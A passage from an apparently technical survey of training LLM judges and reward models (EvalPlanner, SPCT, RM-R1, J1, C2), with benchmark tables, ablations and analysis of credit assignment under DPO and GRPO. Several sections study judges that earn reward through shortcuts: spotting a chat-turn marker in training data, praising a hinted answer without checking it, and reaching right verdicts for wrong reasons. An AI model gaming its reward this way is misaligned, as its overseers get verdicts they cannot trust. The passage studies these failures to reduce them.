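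Some versions of DPO would prevent the cancellation. The *Preference Optimization* documentation for fairseq2, the software library that Saha and colleagues used, lists two such options, both off by default. One divides each trace's score by the trace's length, so the same plan would count for more in a short trace than in a long one. The other adds a term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred trace, including its plan.

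Even this extra term would not pick out the best plans. It would count a plan once for every pair that includes it, which is $r(4-r)$ times in each order. So a plan that succeeded in one of four attempts would get the same weight as one that succeeded in three, and a plan that always succeeded would get none.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a similar situation in training general reasoning models, where the preferred and rejected outputs start with the same text. It removes the shared tokens from the DPO loss so that training concentrates on the parts that differ. In EvalPlanner, the shared text is the plan, which the method is meant to improve.

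Training can still change plans by less direct routes. SFT uses one right trace per question, drawn at random, so it favours plans with more right executions. In the example above, with only those two plans and one order, plan A would supply the training example four times out of five. This selection is limited to 5,000 questions, with a single example for each.

DPO may also shift the plans as a side effect, because the same parameters produce the plan and the execution. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which two outputs are identical except for their last token. The longer the shared opening, the more likely training is to raise or lower the probability of both outputs together. This result is only a rough guide to EvalPlanner, whose executions differ in far more than one token, but it shows how a plan could become more or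 less likely for reasons unrelated to whether it led to good verdicts.

DPO directly trains the judge to use a plan. Given the same plan, the judge becomes more likely to write an execution that ends in the right verdict. This is useful, since a good plan helps little if the judge misreads the answers, but it differs from learning to write better plans.

### Results on five benchmarks

Saha and colleagues trained two 70-billion-parameter judges, one from Llama-3.1 and one from Llama-3.3. The strongest competing judge in most of their tests was Skywork-Critic, which was trained from Llama-3.1-70B on 80,000 preference pairs. All scores are percentages from 2025.

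| Benchmark | Llama-3.1 seed | EvalPlanner from Llama-3.1 | Skywork-Critic | Llama-3.3 seed | EvalPlanner from Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 56.6 |

FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench use position-consistent accuracy, and the other two use a single random order.

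EvalPlanner's RewardBench score of 93.9% was the highest for a generative reward model at the time. It was only 0.6 points above Skywork-Critic's score, but nearly ten points above the seed model's. EvalPlanner used about a quarter as many preference pairs as Skywork-Critic and needed no human labels for them.

The lead is larger on RM-Bench. On its hard comparisons, where style favours the worse answer, the Llama-3.3 judge scored 84.3%, compared with 73.1% for Skywork-Critic and 64.8% for the seed model. Its score on the easy comparisons was slightly lower, at 81.1%, so formatting and length seem to have had little influence on its verdicts.

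Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval themselves to test judging where a plan should help most. It has 205 pairs of answers to requests with up to five constraints, such as a word limit or a required style. The same small model wrote both answers in a pair, so they are alike in style, but only one satisfies every constraint. EvalPlanner's best score is 65.4% and Skywork-Critic's is 52.2%, a difference of 27 pairs.

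However, part of that lead comes from the newer seed model. Llama-3.3 already scored 52.2% on FollowBenchEval before EvalPlanner training, the same as Skywork-Critic. The fairer comparison is with the EvalPlanner judge that started from Llama-3.1, as Skywork-Critic did. That judge beat Skywork-Critic by 4.4 points (nine pairs) on FollowBenchEval and 5.9 points on RM-Bench.

On JudgeBench, the Llama-3.3 judge judged two fewer of the 350 pairs correctly than Skywork-Critic, so the two are practically equal. The Llama-3.1 judge was more than six points behind and had barely improved on its seed model. With Llama-3.3, training raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 43.9% to 56.1% and on mathematics from 55.4% to 69.6%, but accuracy on coding fell slightly, from 45.2% to 42.9%. Any unit tests in EvalPlanner's plans did not visibly help on these difficult coding questions.

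On PPE, the fifth benchmark, the Llama-3.3 judge scored 70.2% on questions with checkable answers, up from 65.7% before training. On human preferences, it scored 65.6%, compared with 65.9% before training. This pattern is expected from the training data, which contained correct and incorrect solutions, as well as answers that missed the request, but no examples of people preferring one reasonable answer to another.

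The method was less dependable in a smaller model. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.5% to 83.0%, close to that of a 70-billion-parameter model not trained with the method. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, so all of the gain came from the other three categories. When Whitehouse and colleagues evaluated the small judge on the other benchmarks, it improved by about 14 points on RM-Bench and 15 on FollowBenchEval, but scored slightly below its seed model on JudgeBench (30.2% against 32.3%) and PPE (54.1% against 55.5%).

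### Which parts of the training helped

Saha and colleagues used the same small experiment, with 2,500 MATH questions, to compare both forms of plan and stages of training. SFT raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 86.8%, barely above the verdict-only judge's 86.2%. Adding one round of DPO raised it to 90.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from DPO, which, according to the formula, contrasts executions of the same plan.

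They also varied how many traces they sampled for each question:

| Plans | Executions per plan | Traces | Most pairs possible | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 88.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 90.5 |

The column of possible pairs follows from the pairing rule, assuming half the executions use each order. Two extra plans added 0.5 points, and doubling the executions added 1.2. This fits the idea that DPO mainly improves execution, because more executions of the same plan allow more contrasts. But the larger settings also provide more training data, and differences of this size could partly be noise.

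Training with two rounds of DPO worked better than training on all the data in one round. After one round on 5,000 answer pairs, the full method scored 92.3%. A single round on all 22,000 pairs reached only 92.5%, whereas a first round on 5,000 and a second on the remaining 17,000 reached 93.9%. In the single round, the seed model generated every trace. In the two-round version, the partly trained judge generated the later traces, so they contained the mistakes it was still making rather than those it had already learned to avoid. Saha and colleagues ran only two rounds but suggest that more might help.

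The source of the training questions made little difference to the overall result. Judges trained on 2,500 questions from either MATH or WildChat averaged about 90.5% over the four RewardBench categories. Training on MATH questions led to better scores on reasoning (93.4% against 89.3%), while training on WildChat questions led to better scores on hard chat (82.9% against 79.8%).

Training on mathematics alone also raised accuracy on the safety category from 82.8% to 90.1%. MATH problems contain nothing about when a chatbot should refuse a request, so the judge probably learned a general skill from them, such as comparing answers carefully before deciding. The seed model may already have had suitable safety criteria but applied them poorly.

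### Planning compared with ordinary reasoning

The rise from 86.2% to 90.5% does not show how much planning contributes beyond ordinary reasoning, because none of these experiments includes a judge given the same SFT and DPO but left to reason freely before its verdict, without a separate plan. Unlike the finished EvalPlanner, the verdict-only judge wrote no reasoning and had no DPO. The judges with restricted plans, described in the previous section, still wrote a plan.

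Whitehouse and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They used the same 22,000 answer pairs but trained with reinforcement learning (covered in the next section). They prompted one version of their 8-billion-parameter judge to reason before answering, and gave the other an EvalPlanner-style prompt to write a plan, carry it out, and then give a verdict.

| Benchmark | Free reasoning (%) | Plan, then execution (%) |
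|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 50.2 |

Each version was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. The separate plan did best on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, but these are the two smallest benchmarks, and the differences were about eight and four pairs, respectively. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that their method works about equally well with either prompt.

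The free-reasoning prompt also asked the judge to state its criteria and, when helpful, to write a reference answer, so the result does not mean that criteria are useless. The two versions differed in whether the judge wrote this material in a separate plan or as part of its reasoning. At this model size and with this training method, a separate plan made no clear difference to accuracy.

The paper also compares EvalPlanner with a model fine-tuned from the same starting model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 800,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's much larger model R1. This DeepSeek model had no specialised training as a judge, but it scored 80.8% on RM-Bench, close to EvalPlanner's 82.1%, and was slightly ahead on both parts of PPE. General reasoning ability could therefore explain most of EvalPlanner's gain on RM-Bench. But the DeepSeek model was about 7 points behind EvalPlanner on RewardBench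 and about 11 behind on both JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval. EvalPlanner's advantage on those three benchmarks could come from its plans or from training on thousands of judgments with known winners.

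## Learning principles and rubrics by reinforcement learning: SPCT, RM-R1 and J1

In EvalPlanner's DPO pairs, the right and wrong judgments share a plan, so training does not directly favour the plans that work. Three methods from April and May 2025 use GRPO instead. The judge samples several judgments of the same answers, each with its own criteria, and training makes both the criteria and the reasoning in judgments with the right verdict more likely. Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, trains a judge to write principles. RM-R1, from a group led by the University of Illinois, trains one to write a rubric or solve the problem itself. J1, from Meta, lets the judge reason more freely.

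### Principles as part of the judgment

SPCT produces a pointwise judge that reads the question and all the answers together, writes a set of principles, applies them in a critique, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call the trained judges DeepSeek-GRM (GRM is short for generative reward model). The main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B.

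In Constitutional AI, people wrote the principles and the model received them as input. SPCT makes them part of the output:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, the $y_i$ are the $n$ answers, the $p_i$ are the $m$ principles and $C$ is the critique, from which a program extracts the scores. The same model, with parameters θ, writes both the principles and the critique, so training on whole judgments can change both.

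SPCT's principles depend on the answers as well as the question, so they can address differences between the answers. If only one of two answers about a medicine mentions the maximum dose, the judge can write a principle about dosage and give it a large weight. EvalPlanner's seed model could not do this because it was given only the question when it wrote its plans. But SPCT risks fitting its principles to the answers being judged, a problem Rosset and colleagues found with the criteria in their early verifier.

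### Filtered judgments before reinforcement learning

Early tests by Liu and colleagues suggested that an untrained model gains little from its own principles, so they train the judge in two stages. The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, is SFT on filtered judgments. It mainly teaches the judge to write principles and critiques in the right format for any number of answers.

DeepSeek-V2.5, a much larger model, writes three judgments for each item in a collection of preference data. A program compares the scores with the gold label and discards the wrong judgments. It also drops items for which all three judgments are right, as too easy.

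When an item has several answers, a judgment counts as right only if the best answer scores strictly higher than every other. The order of the remaining answers doesn't matter. Some items have only one answer, which a program can check. The label is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the judge's score must match the label exactly.

This filter would leave out many of the hardest items, so Liu and colleagues add hinted sampling. The prompt reveals which answer is best, the model writes one judgment, and the program keeps it if the scores agree with the hint. The model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A model told that answer B is correct can praise B's solution without checking its steps, and the filter still accepts the critique because it checks only the scores. *Auto-Rubric* has a similar weakness.

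The stage uses 186,000 filtered judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples. The general examples are necessary because the judge starts from the pretrained version of Gemma, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Without them, average accuracy after this stage falls from 68.8% to 63.3%. Leaving out the hinted judgments lowers it to 68.0%, so they helped despite their shortcuts, but leaving out the unhinted ones lowers it further, to 67.4%.

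The name "self-principled" fits this stage loosely, because the judge learns from principles that a larger model wrote. It begins to learn from its own principles during reinforcement learning.

### One reward for the whole judgment

During reinforcement learning, the judge writes four judgments for each of 237,000 items. Each judgment receives a reward of 1 if it passes the same test as before and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the principles, the accuracy of the critique or the gap between the scores, so scores of 9 and 2 receive the same reward as 6 and 5. GRPO then gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, from the first principle to the last score.

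A correct verdict is better evidence that the principles helped when the judge has more answers to choose from. A judge that scores at random, without ties, will put the best answer first half the time when there are two answers, but only a quarter of the time when there are four.

DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model R1 partly for correct formatting. SPCT has no format reward and relies instead on a larger KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty that keeps the judge close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and 0.08 was the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench and the harmlessness questions in RMB, and became biased towards some other domains. The strong penalty prevented this but presumably also limits how far the principles can move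 from those the judge learned to imitate.

### How accurate the SPCT judge is

The table gives accuracy in percent from April 2025. All the judges start from Gemma-2-27B, and each writes one judgment by choosing the most probable next token at every step (greedy decoding). The last column is the unweighted average of the four benchmark scores.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
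|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, full SPCT | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Without principle generation | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Without filtered judgments | 84.0 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Without either | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary pairwise judge, similar training | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
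| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Removing principle generation lowers the judge's score by 2.4 points, more than removing either training stage does. The judge then performs about as well as an ordinary pairwise judge with similar training. Scores fall on all four benchmarks, most of all on RewardBench. This is better evidence for written criteria than EvalPlanner's ablations provided, but a judge without principles probably also writes less before scoring, so some of the drop could come from reduced computation.

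The gains from the two training stages overlap. From a baseline of 66.1%, training on filtered judgments alone adds 2.7 points and reinforcement learning alone adds 2.6, but together they add only 3.8. When reinforcement learning follows training on filtered judgments, most of its gains are on RMB and on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, where accuracy rises from 79.2% to 83.8%. The judgments also become longer on those reasoning questions, but barely change in length on ordinary chat and become slightly shorter on safety.

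As in EvalPlanner, training on mathematics helped in other domains. When Liu and colleagues removed all the MATH data, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% on hard chat and from 88.0% to 85.3% on safety, but by only 1.3 points on reasoning.

DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average of 69.9% was slightly below GPT-4o's 71.3%, although voting over 32 judgments filtered by a meta reward model raised it to 72.8%. The model was weakest on questions with checkable answers, where it scored 59.8%, compared with 66.7% for a scalar model trained on largely the same preference data. On the Python programming questions, it scored 50.1%, no better than chance, while the scalar model scored 68.8%.

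With the correct answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM-27B's accuracy on the same set rose from 59.8% to 91.6%:

| Question type | No reference (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 59.8 | 75.9 |

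The judge could compare an answer with a reference but often could not work out the correct answer on its own. A principle such as "the final answer must be correct" applies to every mathematics question but helps little if the judge can't tell which answer is correct. The smaller gain on IFEval makes sense, because many different texts can satisfy an instruction about length or wording, and a reference shows only one of them.

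Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model detects hidden features of reasoning questions and their answers. But it was worse than DeepSeek-GRM-27B at picking the best of several answers to RMB's harmlessness questions, succeeding 33.6% of the time compared with 57.0%.

Scoring every answer separately also makes the SPCT judge flexible. On RMB questions with several answers, it was about equally accurate whether it was given them two at a time or all at once. It can also rate a single answer, which a pairwise judge cannot easily do. On ReaLMistake, a test of finding errors in single answers, its ROC-AUC was 72.2 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), compared with 65.8 for the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-27B.

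### RM-R1: a rubric for chat and a solution for reasoning

A judge that often can't tell which answer is correct may do better if it solves the problem before reading the answers closely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, build this into the prompt of a pairwise judge, which proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning includes mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge, while chat includes open conversation, rewriting and safety.
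2. For a reasoning task, it writes its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with weights and a justification for them.
3. It compares the answers with its solution or rubric, quoting or summarising the relevant passages.
4. It names the better answer.

Others have since adopted the format. The reward model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) writes the same fields for task type, rubric and evaluation, and can also declare a tie. Its developers tested it on in-house data from the online retailer Shopee.

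RM-R1's training begins with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial judgments, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on difficult chat questions. OpenAI's o3 rewrote these, using the faulty judgment and the correct verdict. The distillation set had about 8,700 examples, and reinforcement learning then used another 64,000 pairs. The corrected judgments resemble SPCT's hinted ones, because o3 was also given the correct verdict before it wrote the reasons.

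The reward is again 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A format reward made no significant difference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model having already learned the format through distillation. Their KL coefficient is 0.001, far below SPCT's.

They measured the contribution of each part on RewardBench, starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average (%) |
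|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + sorting by task type | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning with no instruction to write a rubric provides 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Each later addition is worth 0.6 or 0.7 points, which could be chance, so the table supports a weaker conclusion than Chen and colleagues' claim that sorting, distillation and reinforcement learning are all indispensable. The results by category are more convincing. Rubrics helped on hard chat and safety but not on reasoning, and reasoning scores improved by 2.1 points once the judge solved the reasoning problems itself.

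RewardBench may also be too easy to show what the written reasoning contributes. A model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to give verdicts without reasoning scored 90.9% there, almost the same as RM-R1. The gap was larger on RM-Bench (75.4% against 79.1% for RM-R1) and RMB (65.9% against 73.0%). Chen and colleagues did not repeat the step-by-step comparison on those two benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the larger gap comes from rubrics and how much from reasoning in general.

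A second version of RM-R1 makes rubrics look less essential. It starts from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning, and its prompt, as printed in the paper, calls only for an evaluation and a verdict. It averaged 81.5% over the three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the version that writes rubrics. It did better on RM-Bench (83.9% against 79.1%) and worse on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%), which tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

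Distillation may matter more for the content of the rubrics than for accuracy. Chen and colleagues compare two 14-billion-parameter judges on a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained by reinforcement learning alone weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%, and chose a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1, which was also trained by distillation, weighted accuracy at 40% and chose a shorter, explained list, on the grounds that the bare list included symptoms not typical of the disease. The first rubric is clearly worse for a medical question because it leaves out accuracy.

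But RM-R1's critique is itself partly wrong, because one of the symptoms it objected to, vision loss, is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease. The judge made a factual error in applying a sensible criterion but still reached the verdict that Chen and colleagues count as right, so its judgment would have earned the full reward in training.

Distillation also made training steadier. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning without being distilled first, its judgments grew longer as training progressed, and its reward dropped sharply near the end. The distilled model's reward rose smoothly.

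### J1: reinforcement learning without prepared judgments

Whitehouse and colleagues train J1 without such an opening stage, applying GRPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They use the 22,000 synthetic pairs that Saha and colleagues made for EvalPlanner. The judge samples five judgments per prompt, and the basic reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 learns to outline criteria, compare the answers with its own reference answer, and re-evaluate whether the answers are correct. The prompt already asks for the first two, so the judge did not discover them unaided, though reinforcement learning may have taught it to use them better. Re-evaluation is more likely to have been learned, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

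J1 was trained on the same pairs as EvalPlanner, which allows a fair comparison. At 70 billion parameters, J1 was ahead by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, 3.9 on FollowBenchEval and 2.7 on PPE's checkable questions, and the two were within a point of each other on the other benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter J1 led on every benchmark, by almost 12 points on JudgeBench. These results favour J1's GRPO over EvalPlanner's two rounds of DPO, although J1 also used a different prompt.

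J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM-27B is weaker evidence for the effect of training. On PPE's checkable questions, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% and DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues partly attribute the lead to their synthetic data, but Llama-3.3-70B already scored 65.7% before J1 training. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 76.5% and beat J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench.

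Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias through the reward. One version puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch. Another gives the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdicts are right in both orders. They also trained a pointwise J1, which scores one answer at a time, so its scores cannot depend on the order. It trains on the same pairs and gets a reward of 1 when it scores the better answer higher. The table shows the results at 8 billion parameters.

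| Version of J1 | PPE, right in both orders (%) | PPE, changed verdicts or ties (%) | JudgeBench, right in both orders (%) | JudgeBench, changed verdicts or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

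The consistency reward made the judge more consistent, but its accuracy on PPE in the original order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. This reward is also harder to earn by guessing, so earning it is better evidence of sound reasoning. The main J1 models still use both orders with the simpler reward.

The pointwise judge produced ties far less often than the pairwise judges changed their verdicts. Its reward is less direct because it depends on two separate judgments. If the judge scores the good answer fairly but overrates the bad one, it can receive no reward for either judgment.

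Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Unless their implementation departs from the standard formula or treats outputs without a verdict differently, these changes are probably noise between training runs and give a rough idea of how much such results vary.

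### What a right verdict reinforces

| | SPCT | RM-R1 | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Principles | Rubric for chat, own solution for reasoning | Criteria within free reasoning |
| Judge's output | A score for each answer | The better answer | The better answer (main version) |
| Judgments to imitate first | 186,000, filtered | About 8,700, from Claude and o3 | None |
| Items for reinforcement learning | 237,000 | 64,000 | 22,000 |
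| Reward, right or wrong | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 1 or 0 |
| Samples per item | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| KL coefficient | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.01 (8B), 0 (70B) |

All three methods reward only the outcome, either a verdict or a ranking by scores. This leaves a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a judgment deserve credit for its success. If judgment $i$ contains criteria $z_i$, an execution $e_i$ and a verdict $y_i$, GRPO changes the model's parameters roughly in the direction

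$$A_i \,\nabla \log p(z_i) \;+\; A_i \,\nabla \log p(e_i, y_i \mid z_i)$$

leaving out the KL penalty and some details of scaling. The advantage $A_i$ multiplies both terms, so the criteria no longer cancel as they do in EvalPlanner's DPO loss.

In the earlier example, plan A led to the right verdict four times out of four and plan B one time out of four. If GRPO received the same eight judgments as one group, each right one would have an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The advantages would add up to about 3.1 for plan A and −3.1 for plan B, so GRPO would make plan A more likely and plan B less likely.

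The judge usually writes new criteria for every sample, so each set of criteria gets only one verdict, which is a noisy signal of its quality. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the correct answer is a tidy list while the wrong one is a paragraph. One judgment uses the criterion "gives the correct temperature" and another uses "is well formatted". Both choose the list, so both receive the same advantage.

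Over many questions, some of these mistakes average out. If formatting had nothing to do with quality, the second criterion would be right only half the time, and training would favour better ones. But if the tidier answer wins 70% of the training pairs, while the judge can check a calculation correctly only 60% of the time, training will favour formatting. GRPO rewards the criteria that lead this judge to correct verdicts, and those are not always the most relevant criteria. Criteria that have no effect on the verdict can also persist, because they receive the same credit as the useful ones beside them.

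The training data can contain even stronger shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in one source, which made up about 30% of the Skywork preference data, every rejected answer contained a special marker for the start of a chat turn and no accepted answer did. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker and writing any plausible rubric. Chen and colleagues removed the source, but SPCT's training data also drew on the Skywork collection, so the same shortcut may have been available there.

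They also argue mathematically that reinforcement learning resists shortcuts better than imitation does. Suppose a shortcut disagrees with the correct verdict in a share δ of all cases, but in only a smaller share ε of those that pass a quality filter. Abandoning the shortcut then improves the imitation loss by ε and the reinforcement learning reward by δ. If the filter keeps 80% of cases, and the shortcut fails on 1% of those and 21% of the rest, ε is 1% and δ is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. The incentive to drop the shortcut is then five times as strong under reinforcement learning as under imitation.

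This argument depends on the shortcut sometimes giving the wrong verdict during training. The special marker never gave a wrong verdict, so δ was zero on those pairs and abandoning the marker would not have raised the reward. The argument also covers only verdicts, because a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason already gets the maximum reward.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

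*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a similar fault in models that solve problems, where 18.2% of the steps in correct answers were wrong and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect answers were right. A single reward for the whole output would have reinforced those wrong steps and discouraged those right ones.

The most direct evidence about judges comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It split the reasons human experts gave for a preference into separate points, and used a language model to count how many a judge also made. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the experts preferred. Like the experts, o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini cited emoji, labels and a heading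 that claimed the limit had been met, which matched none of the experts' four points.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. When they rewarded only the verdict, the share of expert reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. One-sided praise, in which the judge praises one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of its reasons. They conclude that the judge stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

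When the verdict reward was multiplied by a score for matching the experts' reasons, the judge recovered 37.2% of those reasons and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger judge's accuracy on JudgeBench also rose, from 75.7% with the verdict reward alone to 82.0% with the combined reward. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The combined reward is expensive because it needs human explanations, which verdict-only training was meant to avoid.

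Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) measured the same fault in RM-R1 itself. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point of a reference explanation. The figures below are for HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations.

| Judge | Right verdicts (%) | Share of those with the wrong reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 72.9 | 45.8 |
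| Qwen3-8B, reward for the verdict | 72.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for verdict and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for the verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 |
| RM-R1-32B, writes rubrics | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| RM-R1-32B, from the DeepSeek reasoning model | 73.2 | 50.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in the 14-billion-parameter model but hardly changed them in the smaller one. The two RM-R1 judges have similar accuracy, but the one that writes rubrics gives the wrong reasons much less often. This may be due to its rubrics, its distillation from Claude and o3, or its different starting model. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, so the figures partly measure agreement with Gemini.

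Both remedies assess the reasons as a whole and don't reward the criteria separately. *Rationale Matters* (2026), which trains judges of answers about images, adds a separate check on the rubric during reinforcement learning. Its judge's score on one benchmark rose from 79.4% after fine-tuning to 82.9% after reinforcement learning, but that gain combines the effects of the check and of reinforcement learning itself.

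*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) more clearly separates the credit for solving tasks from the credit for writing their rubrics, in a system where one model does both. If the reward for the final task also trained the rubrics, the two roles could adapt to each other, and rubric scores could rise without the work improving. The method therefore holds a rubric fixed, uses it to score several attempts at the same subtask, and rewards it for ranking them in the same order as their verified outcomes. A rubric that happens to favour one good attempt gets little reward if it ranks the others wrongly.

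## Training a separate model to write the rubric

When one model writes both the rubric and the verdict, a reward for the verdict can't separate the rubric's effect from that of the judging. If a separate model writes the rubric, researchers can measure its effect by changing only the rubric, keeping the judge, question and answers the same, and comparing the verdicts. Several groups published methods of this kind between October 2025 and July 2026. The methods differ in how they score rubrics and in whether a larger model writes the initial rubrics.

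### How C2 decides whether a rubric helps

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model in two roles. As the generator, it reads the question and both answers and writes a rubric made up of a short analysis of what the user wants and a few questions for checking the answers. As the judge, it picks the better answer with or without that rubric. The only labels are the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset built from AI feedback, so nobody has to define a good rubric.

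The judge margin measures how strongly the judge leans towards the right answer. If $c$ is the question with its two answers, $l$ the preferred answer and $\bar{l}$ the other one, the margins without a rubric and with rubric $r$ are

$$m_\emptyset = \log p(l \mid c) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c), \qquad m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

A positive margin means that the judge favours the right answer. For each question, the generator writes 16 rubrics, and a program sorts them into two sets:

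$$\mathcal{R}^+ = \{r : m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)\}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^- = \{r : m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)\}$$

A rubric counts as helpful if it shifts the judge's preference toward the right response and the judge ends up preferring that response. It counts as misleading if it shifts the judge's preference toward the wrong response and the judge ends up preferring that one. Rubrics that meet neither definition are left out of both sets.

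One problem in Kawabata and Sugawara's paper is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Answer A gives 72, which is correct. Answer B gives 120 because it leaves out a pair of factors. The rubrics and probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Rubric question | Probability of choosing A | Margin | Set |
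|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.40 | −0.41 | |
| Does the answer consider every pair of factors? | 0.80 | 1.39 | Helpful |
| Is the final answer 72? | 0.95 | 2.94 | Helpful |
| Does the answer use the right formula? | 0.45 | −0.20 | Neither |
| Is the final answer 120? | 0.10 | −2.20 | Misleading |

The question about the formula moves the judge in the right direction, but the judge would still pick B, so the rubric doesn't count as helpful. If the judge had started at 0.60 instead of 0.40, a rubric would need to raise that number above 0.60 to be helpful or lower it below 0.50 to be misleading.

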